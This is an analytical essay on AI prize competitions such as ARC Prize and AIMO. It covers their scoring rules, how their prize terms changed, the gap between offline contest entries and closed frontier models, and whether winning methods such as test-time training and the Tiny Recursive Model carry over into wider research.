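ARC Prize kept its target at 85% when it replaced ARC-AGI-1 with the harder ARC-AGI-2. According to its technical report on 2025, two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles, so 85% looked like a modest standard for a machine. The same target is demanding on ARC-AGI-2, where the average person scores well below 85%.

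### What 100% means in ARC-AGI-3

The $700,000 target for ARC-AGI-3 is the strictest of the six. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best of them sets the baseline. A program's score on a level it completes is

(human actions / program's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. A program that needs 100 actions where the baseline player needed 10 therefore scores 1% on that level, not 10%.

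Squaring also increases the penalty for small inefficiencies. A program that completed every level but took 10% more actions than the baseline would score 83%. A program could get Tufa Labs' winning score of 72.56% by completing every level with about 17% more actions than the baseline, though Tufa Labs' program may instead have played some levels efficiently and failed others.

Each level's score is capped at 1, so a strong performance on one level can't make up for a single wasted action on another. Most of the untrained humans in the headline would not qualify for the $700,000 prize.

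This target nevertheless seemed more attainable by the end of the year. The Decoder reports that every frontier model tested at the launch in March scored below 1%, but in December Faisal reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with developer-designed features.

A target can also become too easy, as 85% on ARC-AGI-2 may have by 2026. If a target stays open for years, it gets easier each time a company releases a stronger model, and the organiser may pay for progress that would have happened anyway.

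### How ARC Prize changed its terms

ARC Prize responded to two years without a grand prize winner by making most of its ARC-AGI-2 prize money available whether or not anyone reached the target score. In an early version of the 2026 rules, it said that 2026 was the last year of ARC-AGI-2 contests and that the grand prize would "be awarded this year to the top score". It later changed the rules to spread the money more widely.

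| Terms | First place, below 85% | First place, above 85% | Share of the money that depended on 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $25,000 | $25,000 and a share of $700,000 | 93% |
| Early 2026 | $425,000 | Up to $625,000 | 29% |
| Final 2026 | $75,000 | Up to $225,000 | 21% |

The last column leaves out the separate prizes for papers and the $175,000 reserve from 2025. The final terms also offered $275,000 for the best written account of a solution, whether or not the solution reached 85%.

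In the early version, second prize was $50,000, which was $375,000 less than first prize. If the top two teams had finished as close together as fourth and fifth place did in 2025, a lucky guess could have decided who got most of the money. The final terms reduced the difference to $25,000, and eight teams received prizes instead of five.

Judging a paper is less objective than counting solved puzzles, but it lets the organiser pay for an explanation that other people can use. Accuracy was still one of six equally weighted criteria in the 2025 paper awards, along with qualities such as novelty and how well the paper explained why the method worked.

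The new terms made little difference to the total paid. If four teams had passed 85% under the 2025 rules, ARC Prize would have paid $750,000 for scores. Under the 2026 rules it paid $700,000, including the prize for the written account. But the teams had known since the spring that most of this money would be awarded, so spending months on an entry was less risky.

The ARC Prize rules let the organiser give more or fewer awards "based on the spirit of the prize", which allowed four teams to share a bonus meant for the first team. This flexibility helps when several teams deserve the money, but entrants have to trust the organiser not to use it to give less.

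ARC Prize also set a threshold for its *Paper Prize*, which offered $75,000 for the top three papers and set aside $375,000 for any others that the judges scored above 4.5 out of 5. Faisal reports that the paper track drew 708 submissions and that ARC Prize paid nearly $1 million in total. The ARC-AGI-2 prizes, the guaranteed ARC-AGI-3 prizes and the top three papers account for $925,000 of that. ARC Prize can therefore have paid at most about $75,000 of the extra paper money, so few papers seem to have met the threshold.

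### What an unclaimed prize tells outsiders

An unclaimed prize shows that no eligible entrant did the task under the competition's rules before the deadline. It is stronger evidence that AI can't do the task if a capable system would have been likely to enter and win.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that some existing AI system can do a task. The strongest systems run on their developers' servers and can't enter, so even if one of them is capable, there is a 90% chance that the prize will go unclaimed. If no system is capable, it will certainly go unclaimed. After hearing that nobody won, the person should lower the estimate from 50% to

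(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

The same news can be strong evidence about the systems that could enter, even when it is almost no evidence about AI in general. Suppose the person also gives a 50% chance that a team could do the task with open-weight models and the contest's hardware, and thinks such a team would win 80% of the time. An unclaimed prize then lowers the 50% estimate to about 17%. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

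The AIMO Prize's $5 million is an extreme case because systems have already done what it was designed to encourage. AIMO Prize proposed that a model receive the problems in the same form as human contestants and write solutions that experts could grade by normal olympiad standards. NVIDIA's system did this when it won gold at the 2026 IMO, and Moshkov and colleagues report that its four fully correct proofs were ready within 76 minutes. The prize may be unclaimed only because of its conditions on approved contests and public sharing, so its unclaimed status is not evidence that open AI systems fall short of gold.

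Sometimes an unclaimed prize does agree with other evidence. Nobody reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and even Poetiq's much more expensive system managed only 54%, so the puzzles were difficult for AI at the time, although they did not stay difficult for long.

The Konwinski Prize is even weaker evidence. Its best entry fell so far short of 90% that small flaws in the test can't explain the failure. The result was therefore a fair reason not to trust those programs to fix software in early 2025, but the contest's limits made it a poor guide to closed models even then.

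In the Heritage Health Prize, accuracy may have been limited by the data rather than by AI. Programs had to predict the next year's hospital stays from the previous year's insurance claims, and even a much better program could not have used those claims to predict who would have an accident, such as a fall from a ladder.

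## What offline scores say about frontier models

An unclaimed prize or a winning score would be a better guide to AI in general if we knew how far offline entries trail the best closed models. Organisers have measured the gap several times by testing closed models outside the contest. It has varied greatly, and on ARC-AGI-3 it depends heavily on the software around the models.

### Why the leading laboratories stay away

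Contest rules rarely exclude a company by name. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind could in principle enter most of these contests with a model that runs offline. None of them appears to have explained publicly why it doesn't, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from the rules.

The most obvious reason for a laboratory to keep its frontier model out of an offline code competition is secrecy, because the model's parameters have to be on the organiser's machines. Google owns Kaggle, so OpenAI and Anthropic would be handing their most valuable secret to a competitor. ARC Prize's publication rules add to the problem. They let a team build on somebody else's model under its existing licence, but a laboratory that entered its own unreleased model would presumably have to give it away.

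Hardware is another obstacle. Four L4 chips can hold at most 96 billion parameters at eight bits each, and that would leave no memory for running the model. Laboratories don't publish the sizes of their best models, but those models are probably much larger. A laboratory could shrink one, as Frieder did with Qwen, but the score would then be for a version that nobody can buy.

The prize money is also too small to make up for any of this. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at four levels of reasoning effort, with two harnesses each, the eight runs cost about $226,000, three times the first prize in the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest.

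NVIDIA does let its staff enter, and they won the second AIMO round and, as NVARC, the 2025 ARC Prize. NVIDIA earns most of its money from chips, so it has much less to lose by publishing a clever way to run a model, and may even gain if this leads more people to run models.

Other developers take part indirectly, through the open-weight models that entrants build on. Nitarach's AIMO entry used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to solve the problems. Frieder used a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs' first milestone-winning program for ARC-AGI-3 also ran a Qwen model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6. Offline contests therefore test some of the large developers' models, but usually not their best ones.

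The laboratories don't seem to object to the tests themselves. ARC Prize reports that OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published ARC scores with their new models in 2025. They are willing to let an organiser send questions to their servers, which reveals much less than handing over the model would.

### The same 50 problems

The cleanest comparison comes from mathematics. In spring 2025 the AIMO Prize and OpenAI gave the same 50 hidden problems to NVIDIA's winning entry and to o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model. They also ran NVIDIA's program on much more powerful hardware than the contest allowed. The AIMO Prize's own post about the experiment gives these scores:

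| System | Computing power | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's entry | Kaggle's four L4 chips | 33 |
| NVIDIA's entry | Eight H100 chips | 35 |
| o3-preview | Low | 43 |
| o3-preview | Medium | 46 |
| o3-preview | High | 47 |
| o3-preview, counting its second answers | High | 50 |

The contest entry trailed o3-preview by 14 problems. Better hardware narrowed the gap by only two, which could be luck, since the same program can easily score two points higher or lower from one run to the next.

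The hardware limit mattered more than the two-point gain suggests. NVIDIA's team had built its program for four small chips, which is partly why it used a model with only 14 billion parameters. With eight H100s from the start, the team would surely have chosen a larger model. The two-point gain shows only the effect of giving extra computing power to a program designed to manage without it. The other 12 points include the effects of both a better model and the limit on which models the team could use.

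The 12-point lead is too large to be explained by luck. With its highest computing power, o3-preview missed only three problems. In the least favourable case, NVIDIA's program solved all three, and o3-preview alone solved 15 others. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 less than 1% of the time. The eight-point lead at low computing power is less certain, because the least favourable split is 15 to 7, which luck would produce about 13% of the time.

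The last row shows that o3-preview, a frontier model, also had some trouble choosing between its answers, even with a great deal of computing power. For the three problems it missed, the right answer was its second choice. A more severe form of this problem kept contest entries from reaching 47 a year later.

An experiment like this is hard to repeat, because sending the problems to OpenAI used them up as a secret test.

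### The ARC gap from 2024 to 2026

ARC Prize results show the gap over several years, though less exactly. The organisers meant the contest's private puzzles to resemble the semi-private ones used to test closed models, but a difference of a few points between scores on the two sets means little.

| Date | Test | Contest winner | Cost per puzzle | Closed system | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
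| Late 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | Not comparable | o3-preview, 75.7% | At most $100 |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | $0.20 | Claude Opus 4.5, 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | $0.20 | Poetiq's system with Gemini 3 Pro, 54% | $31 |
| Late 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | At most about $0.42 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 95.8% | Not comparable |

ARC Prize tested o3-preview in December 2024, soon after the first contest ended. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet's announcement that it scored 75.7% within a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Unusually, there is also a contest score on the same puzzles. The ARChitects scored 56.0%, about 20 points below o3-preview's score within the $10,000 limit.

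The more expensive version of OpenAI's o3 scored above the contest's 85% threshold, but it cost too much for any contest. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a test on 100 semi-private and 400 public puzzles. If the $10,000 limit covered all 500, it allowed $20 per puzzle. At 172 times that, the more expensive version would have cost more than $3,000 per puzzle. ARC Prize promised to keep running the grand prize contest until somebody reached 85% with an efficient, open-source program.

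In 2025, whether the contest winner or the best closed model scored higher depended on the week. The contest closed on 3 November, with NVARC at 24.03%. A comparison by the software company IntuitionLabs lists OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 17.6%, so the winner was ahead of a leading closed model of the time. Then Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31%, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6%. By the end of December, Poetiq had reached 54% by adding a refinement loop to Gemini, and OpenAI had reported 52.9% for GPT-5.2. In January, the best closed score was 30 points above the contest result, and nearly all of that gap had opened after the contest closed.

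Part of that gap also came from a difference in spending. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, contest entries get a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Running that many puzzles would have cost $264 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $3,720 with Poetiq's system. Even plain Gemini 3 Pro, at 81 cents per puzzle, would have needed nearly twice the budget.

By late 2026, closed models and contest entries scored about the same on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. Chen's contest entry scored 91.25%. The difference between Chen's entry and the best closed model is five or six puzzles out of 120, and two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. Closed models reached this level first, with GPT-5.6 scoring 92.5% by 9 July, about four months before the contest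 ended.

Systems with nearly equal scores on one test can differ widely in ability. Scores near 100% leave little room for a better system to score higher. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but on ARC-AGI-3 Gemini scored 35% and GPT scored 100%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. A test that was still hard in November 2026 would better show whether contest entries had caught up.

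### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 was still hard for contest entries, but comparing them with closed models means choosing between two official scores. Here are the results Faisal reports for the standard harness, with scores for the "Provider Adapter", a harness that uses features designed by the model's developer:

| System | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
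| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%. Its offline program beat OpenAI's best model and Google's Argon by the first column's scores, and was not far behind Anthropic's best model. By the second column's scores, it was about 25 points behind all three. The first column's figure for Fable 5.2 is slightly uncertain, because *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 79%.

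The two harnesses differ in what they keep from earlier turns. On each turn, the language model receives the current grid in a new request, reasons privately, and chooses an action. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chose to keep. The adapter also keeps the private reasoning, and when the conversation gets too long, it compresses the history so that the model can still use its earlier work.

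A model that forgets makes extra moves, and ARC-AGI-3 penalises those heavily. GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore have scored 70.3% by finishing nearly all the games a little less efficiently, rather than by failing 30% of them.

### OpenAI's complaint and Chollet's reply

At first, ARC Prize published one kind of score. In July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games, OpenAI examined the model's attempts and blamed the low score on two features of the official harness.

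The first was that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The second was that the harness deleted the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters. A 64 by 64 grid takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the history could hold at most 42 grids.

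OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, in which the system summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% by the same measure. It argues that people use the model with these settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test without them measures something no customer experiences.

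According to OpenAI, ARC Prize used a plain harness because the organisers thought it would expose a model's weaknesses and make comparisons fairer. If each developer supplies its own memory system, a higher score may come from that system rather than the model. But using the same harness for every model can still be unfair, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning is hurt more when the harness discards that reasoning.

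Chollet largely accepted the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports his view that developers may use general settings that every customer can use and that they did not create for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different models could make comparisons uneven, but found this acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly. This rule seems right because it rewards improvements that would help customers with other tasks and excludes software that a company wrote to win these particular games.

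OpenAI's claim to have overtaken Anthropic was weaker than its complaint. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model a verified score of 30.2%, below the 38.3% OpenAI reported for Sol. But OpenAI's figure came from the public games, which seem to be easier, since Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the same harness. If the 38.3% fell in the same proportion, Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private games, behind Opus 5.

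### Was it the harness or the model?

The same issue returned in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had "saturated" the test with 99.9%. ARC Prize published scores and costs for both harnesses, shown here with the costs to the nearest $1,000:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
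| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

The model cost less to run when it did more thinking, because it needed fewer actions to finish a game and the harness therefore sent fewer requests. Extra thinking also raised the score a great deal with the standard harness, probably because the model had to reconstruct so much on every turn, but it made almost no difference to the score with the adapter.

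The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with both the adapter and reasoning turned off, 34 points more than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The article also corrects a widespread comparison, which had appeared in The Next Web's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because those scores came from different harnesses.

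The headline is overstated, though. Sol scored only 38.3% in July with very similar help from OpenAI's own harness, on what seem to be easier games. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Astra, the newer model, did much better under both conditions, and the harness made a large difference to both models' scores, so it takes both the model and the harness to explain the 99.9%.

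A harness built for these games can raise scores further. Zeng and colleagues made one called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With no change to its parameters, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's.

The 95.35% score is somewhat inflated. Schema's creators reran any game on which Sol scored below 80, using more reasoning, and kept the higher score. Contest entrants couldn't do this, because they wouldn't know a game's score before deciding whether to rerun it. Schema's creators could also see the same 25 public games while developing it, and it might do worse on unfamiliar ones. Still, these advantages are unlikely to account for most of the rise from 38% to 95%.

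This affects how to read the contest result, because contest entrants also build their own harnesses. Tufa Labs had months to design software for ARC-AGI-3, while the closed models in the standard harness had only their own notes. Comparing 72.56% with Astra's 70.3% therefore means comparing a weaker model with specialised help to a stronger one with very little. The adapter scores are a better guide to what frontier models could do at the time, though even those come from general-purpose software. Compared with those scores, offline entries were still well behind on ARC-AGI-3 in late 2026, despite their success on ARC-AGI-2.

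Tufa Labs' contest score of 72.56%, achieved on a single machine without an internet connection, is impressive because open-weight models do badly on these games with ordinary software, as DeepSeek's 5.81% suggests. For its earlier milestone entry, the team credited better base models and image input, and found that its handmade tools hurt performance. ARC Prize could learn more by running the winning program with a closed model instead of the open one. If the score rose to 100%, the remaining gap would be mostly due to the model, and the software Tufa Labs gave away would be about as good as a laboratory's.

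### Why laboratories do take the olympiad

The laboratories treat the International Mathematical Olympiad quite differently. A company can run its model on its own servers, with as much computing power as it likes, and need only show the finished proofs. The result is also easy for the public to understand. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, notes that fewer than 9% of the human contestants reach the gold standard each year.

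In 2025 OpenAI ran its own test of an unreleased model on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the model worked under the rules for human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison, said the company had not built the model for the olympiad and had used new general-purpose methods. If so, the result was better evidence about OpenAI's models in general than a score from a specialised contest entry would have been. But because the model was unreleased, outsiders could not check how much olympiad material it had been trained on.

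The organisers had asked companies to wait until 28 July to announce their results. OpenAI announced its gold on 19 July, right after the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. A company that tests its own model can also withhold a bad result, whereas Kaggle's final leaderboard shows the score of every team on it. A list of laboratories that announced gold therefore shows what some models can do, but not how many others failed.

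Official marking and a common deadline reduced this problem in 2026. But even a fair score on six problems can reveal very little. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* makes this argument about 2025, using difficulty ratings by the olympiad coach Evan Chen. Five of that year's problems were rated 25 or less, which has happened at only one other olympiad since 2000. The sixth was rated 50, a rating only two other problems have received in that period. Google's and OpenAI's models both solved the five easier problems and failed the sixth. Epoch AI argues that AI systems could already solve problems like those five, so the medals mainly showed that they had become more reliable. A model only slightly better than its predecessors and one on the verge of solving the hardest problem would both have scored 35 out of 42.

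## Whether winning methods carry over into research

Contests can influence frontier models as well as measure them, but only if other researchers adopt the methods that win. A method has carried over if it works on tasks outside the contest, people other than its inventors use it, and it still helps when the underlying model gets larger. The last condition matters because a trick that makes up for a small model's weakness may be useless in a larger one.

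### AlexNet and XGBoost

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet challenge with a neural network now called AlexNet. Their program's five guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of photographs, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The entry combined seven networks, but one network alone had an error of about 18% and would still have won.

AlexNet learned its visual features from 1.2 million labelled photographs, while its main rivals used features that people had designed. This method didn't depend on the contest's 1,000 categories, and within two years other groups were using similar networks to locate objects in images. In 2015 a Microsoft team won the challenge with an error of 3.6%, using 152 layers to AlexNet's eight. Most of the parts that fitted AlexNet to its hardware didn't last. Krizhevsky had split the network between two gaming cards because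 each had only 3 GB of memory, and later designers dropped the split when their cards had more.

XGBoost is a program that builds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. It became famous through a 2014 Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, where its creator, Tianqi Chen, shared it with other entrants. A blend of neural networks took first place, and XGBoost received a special award for its usefulness to physicists. A year later, by Chen's count, 17 of the 29 winning solutions described on Kaggle's blog used it.

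XGBoost spread because it works on almost any table of data, handles missing entries and runs quickly on an ordinary computer. The condition about larger models doesn't quite fit a tree method, but XGBoost meets the nearest equivalent because it also works on much larger datasets than the one in the Higgs contest.

### Mathematics data and answer selection

NVIDIA's work on the second AIMO round produced GenSelect, its alternative to voting, and millions of worked solutions for training. Both might be useful elsewhere.

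NVIDIA used data and techniques from the entry to train Llama Nemotron Ultra, a general model with 253 billion parameters, about 18 times as many as the contest model. So the work was used beyond the contest, but by the same company, and NVIDIA's announcement doesn't compare results with and without the contest data.

Solutions written by another model probably become less useful as training data as models improve, because a model learns little from the solutions of a model no better than itself. This may be why Nakago's team found larger models much harder to improve in the next AIMO round.

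GenSelect is less clearly a product of the contest, because the winning entry didn't use it. NVIDIA's 2026 olympiad system also used models to choose among solutions, but it graded each proof separately instead of comparing summaries. Moshkov was first author of the reports on both systems, so expertise may have carried over from the contest more than any particular method did.

### Test-time training after 2024

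Test-time training, which adapts a model to each puzzle's examples before it answers, carried over from one ARC Prize to the next. ARC Prize credits it with the top scores in 2024 and 2025. The contest popularised the technique, which researchers had proposed for image recognition by 2020.

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, measured the effect of training during the test on two small models that had done well in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards: the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) and VARC, which treats each grid as an image. They used the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 to compare 20 combinations of training before and during the test. Giving a model about 20 times as much training during the test raised its score in every matched comparison, by a median of 5.4 percentage points for TRM and 6.1 for VARC.

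At the larger budget, the extra practice took between 149 and 198 hours on one A100 chip, or about 22 to 30 minutes per puzzle. A Kaggle entry has about three minutes per puzzle on four L4 chips, so results from the contest may understate what the technique can do.

N8python reports an even larger effect in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*. A model with 50 million parameters scored 9.0% with a single answer and no training during the test. It scored 47.75% with test-time training, 128 candidate answers and two guesses, though that comparison changes several things at once.

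The work described so far all concerns ARC, but robotics researchers have also built models that learn during use. *T4CT* (2026) describes a robot-control model that updates a small set of its parameters as it works, so it can retain information from earlier in the task. Because the model builds on a method called test-time regression, it is evidence that learning during use is useful elsewhere, but not that the ARC contest influenced robotics. It is also unclear how much the strongest models need test-time training on ARC itself, since Frieder's successful 2026 entry relied on coding agents.

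### What happened to the Tiny Recursive Model

TRM is the best-studied recent case. The network, described in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), refines its answer by applying the same two layers repeatedly. The 2025 contest closed about a month after the paper appeared, and according to ARC Prize, NVARC's winning entry already included parts based on TRM. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) cites more than a dozen successors.

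In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues compared TRM with an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, and with their own improved recursive model. Two of the tasks were new to this kind of model: restoring the missing operators in a sum, and predicting the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules.

| Task | Ordinary transformer | TRM | Improved recursive model |
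|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku | 18.3% | 87.4% | 98.4% |
| Mazes | 8.0% | 80.0% | 84.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1, two guesses | 33.5% | 44.6% | 59.5% |
| Arithmetic, results outside the training range | 7.5% | 36.2% | 71.2% |
| Game of Life, unfamiliar cases | 7.5% | 7.1% | 65.8% |

Recursion helps a lot with Sudoku and mazes but much less with ARC, and TRM was no better than the ordinary transformer at the Game of Life. The improved model has 13.6 million parameters, but Shakhvalieva and colleagues attribute much of its advantage to training choices, such as large batches and limits on how far each step can change the model's internal state. They found that a larger repeated block helped on only some tasks.

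Preparing the data properly can matter as much as the design. TRM originally scored 85.3% on a set of hard mazes. Glass and colleagues corrected an error in how its code made extra training mazes, adjusted the training, and got 94.5% from the same design. Their own simplified model scored 94.2%. It beat TRM on ARC-AGI-1, 50.0% to 44.6%, but its lead on ARC-AGI-2 was half a percentage point, less than one puzzle out of 120.

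### How much of TRM's ARC score came from recursion?

TRM's reported size of 7 million parameters leaves out most of the parameters it learns for ARC. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) counts 6.8 million parameters in the network and another 448.7 million in a table of puzzle labels. Each label is a list of 512 numbers, so the table holds about 876,000 labels, enough for every rotated or recoloured version of the puzzles used in training.

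TRM learns these labels from the puzzles' examples, including those that come with the evaluation puzzles. When it answers, it receives the test grid and the label but not the examples, so the label has to encode the rule.

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) replaced TRM's puzzle labels with wrong ones, and its score fell from 40% to zero. A person who saw only the test grid would also do badly, so this result is weak evidence against TRM. A more serious limitation is that TRM needs more training before it can attempt a new puzzle. Training on the evaluation examples is legitimate, but it lets TRM prepare for all the puzzles together. When Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck gave TRM the puzzles one at a time, its best score was 37.5%.

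Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle accounted for 10.75 percentage points of TRM's 40% score. Repeating the recursion added little, since TRM scored 38.25% after the first step and 40.5% at the end.

An independent developer, mvakde, then got a similar score without recursion. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an ordinary eight-layer transformer that took an hour and a half to train on one gaming graphics card. Removing either its puzzle labels or its way of representing positions in a grid reduced the score to 24%. Recursion therefore isn't necessary to reach 44%, though the 59.5% in the table suggests that it may help beyond that.

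### From puzzles to language

TRM has done worse on text. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2026) adapted it to write one character at a time and compared it with an ordinary transformer given the same amount of computation. The transformer got every character right when copying or reversing a string and 80% right when adding numbers. TRM got between 10% and 12% right on all three tasks. The adaptation may be partly to blame, because it prevented TRM from looking ahead and made it discard its internal notes between characters.

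Sirivella, Newaz and Melo (2026), in *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation*, had more success. They trained a 28-million-parameter version of TRM to write Python and compared it with an ordinary two-layer model of the same size and a larger 20-layer model. Another language model rated TRM's programs above the small model's, with scores that closed 57% of the gap to the large model. But each training step took about 175 times as much computation as the small model's, and the large model's best performance was still better than TRM's.

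Recursion in general looks more promising than TRM's particular design. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes language models that reuse their layers and were trained on BabyLM's 100 million words. One with 404 million parameters scored higher on average than an ordinary model with 1.22 billion, but needed far more computing power. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports competitive language results from TRM's predecessor, a design that did not come out of a contest. TRM itself has attracted many users and solves several kinds of puzzle, but nobody has shown that its design helps large models.

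### Why contests reward methods that do not travel

A contest awards its prize by score, regardless of method. If adding 100 models to a blend raises the score slightly, a sensible entrant adds them, as the Netflix Prize winners did. The sponsor or a later researcher then has to deal with the added complexity.

Entrants also fit their methods to the metric and the hardware. Frieder's cuts to Qwen, for example, might be unnecessary with twice the memory, and a different model would need different cuts.

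Some of this work is more than tuning, because it produces methods that would speed up many models rather than a list of settings that suits one. The techniques that sped up NVIDIA's 2025 mathematics entry can speed up other models too, and NVIDIA put the contest team's improvements into its public NeMo-Skills software. Making models smaller and faster is a research field in its own right, and it matters to anyone who pays to run a model for millions of users. A contest is a good place to test such methods because the time limit is strict and the organiser checks the answers.

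### Which way do ideas flow?

Most of the main components of NVIDIA's mathematics entry came from large companies. The base model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote most of the solutions it was trained on, and Apple had developed the method of drafting text ahead. The team combined these parts well and improved them.

A small model can depend heavily on larger ones. NVARC's 2025 ARC entry used a model with 4 billion parameters, but NVIDIA says the team used progressively stronger open-weight models to help create its artificial puzzles. Little of the computation used to make those puzzles counted towards the contest's limits.

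The best-documented entries of 2026, Nitarach's and Frieder's, started from much larger open-weight models. Contests now seem to measure mainly how well people adapt large laboratories' models. That skill is valuable, but Nitarach's comparison of models and prompts suggests that rising scores may be due more to the laboratories' models than to the entrants' work.

Organisers could separate a winning team's contribution from its base model's by running the base model with a plain harness and publishing both scores. A team that raised its model's score from 40% to 80% would finish behind one that went from 75% to 85%, but it would have contributed more.

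Researchers also use ideas that come out of contests. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* examined TRM's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and found that the hierarchy mattered little. Most of the benefit came from an outer loop that repeatedly refined the answer, raising accuracy from 19% to 39%. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites this analysis in arguing for a simpler design.

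### What papers add, and how to measure influence

TRM scored far below NVARC on ARC-AGI-2, so a contest that paid only for scores would have given it little. The paper prize rewarded an idea that other people could test and improve. ARC Prize received 47 papers in 2024, 90 in 2025 and 708 in 2026, which shows growing interest but not necessarily better ideas.

Compulsory publication also lets people find out why a method works. Roye-Azar and colleagues could test TRM's labels because ARC Prize had published the trained model it used to verify the score. A winner's own report is less likely to establish why the method works if the team changed many things at once and had no time to test them separately. Organisers could ask paper-prize entrants to test their method with each major part removed in turn, and to try it on a second task.

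Citation counts are a poor measure of whether a winning method carries over into research. Rauba and colleagues and Sirivella and colleagues both cite TRM, and their papers add equally to its count, though one reports a failure on text and the other a partial success on code. Counting use, as Chen did for XGBoost, is better, although people may use a popular method out of habit.

The best test would run the same model with and without the winning method, on tasks the method's inventors had not chosen, at two or more model sizes and with equal computing power. For TRM, existing comparisons with ordinary transformers range from a gain of 69 percentage points on Sudoku to a loss of 89 points on copying text. Testing many methods this way used to take too much work, because each team's software needs its own setup. AI agents have made it more practical. *Re-entering Thirty Years of Spatial Prediction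 Contests and Designing the Next* (2026) describes using them to install, run and check 25 methods in one environment, on data from past contests to predict quantities such as rainfall across a map.
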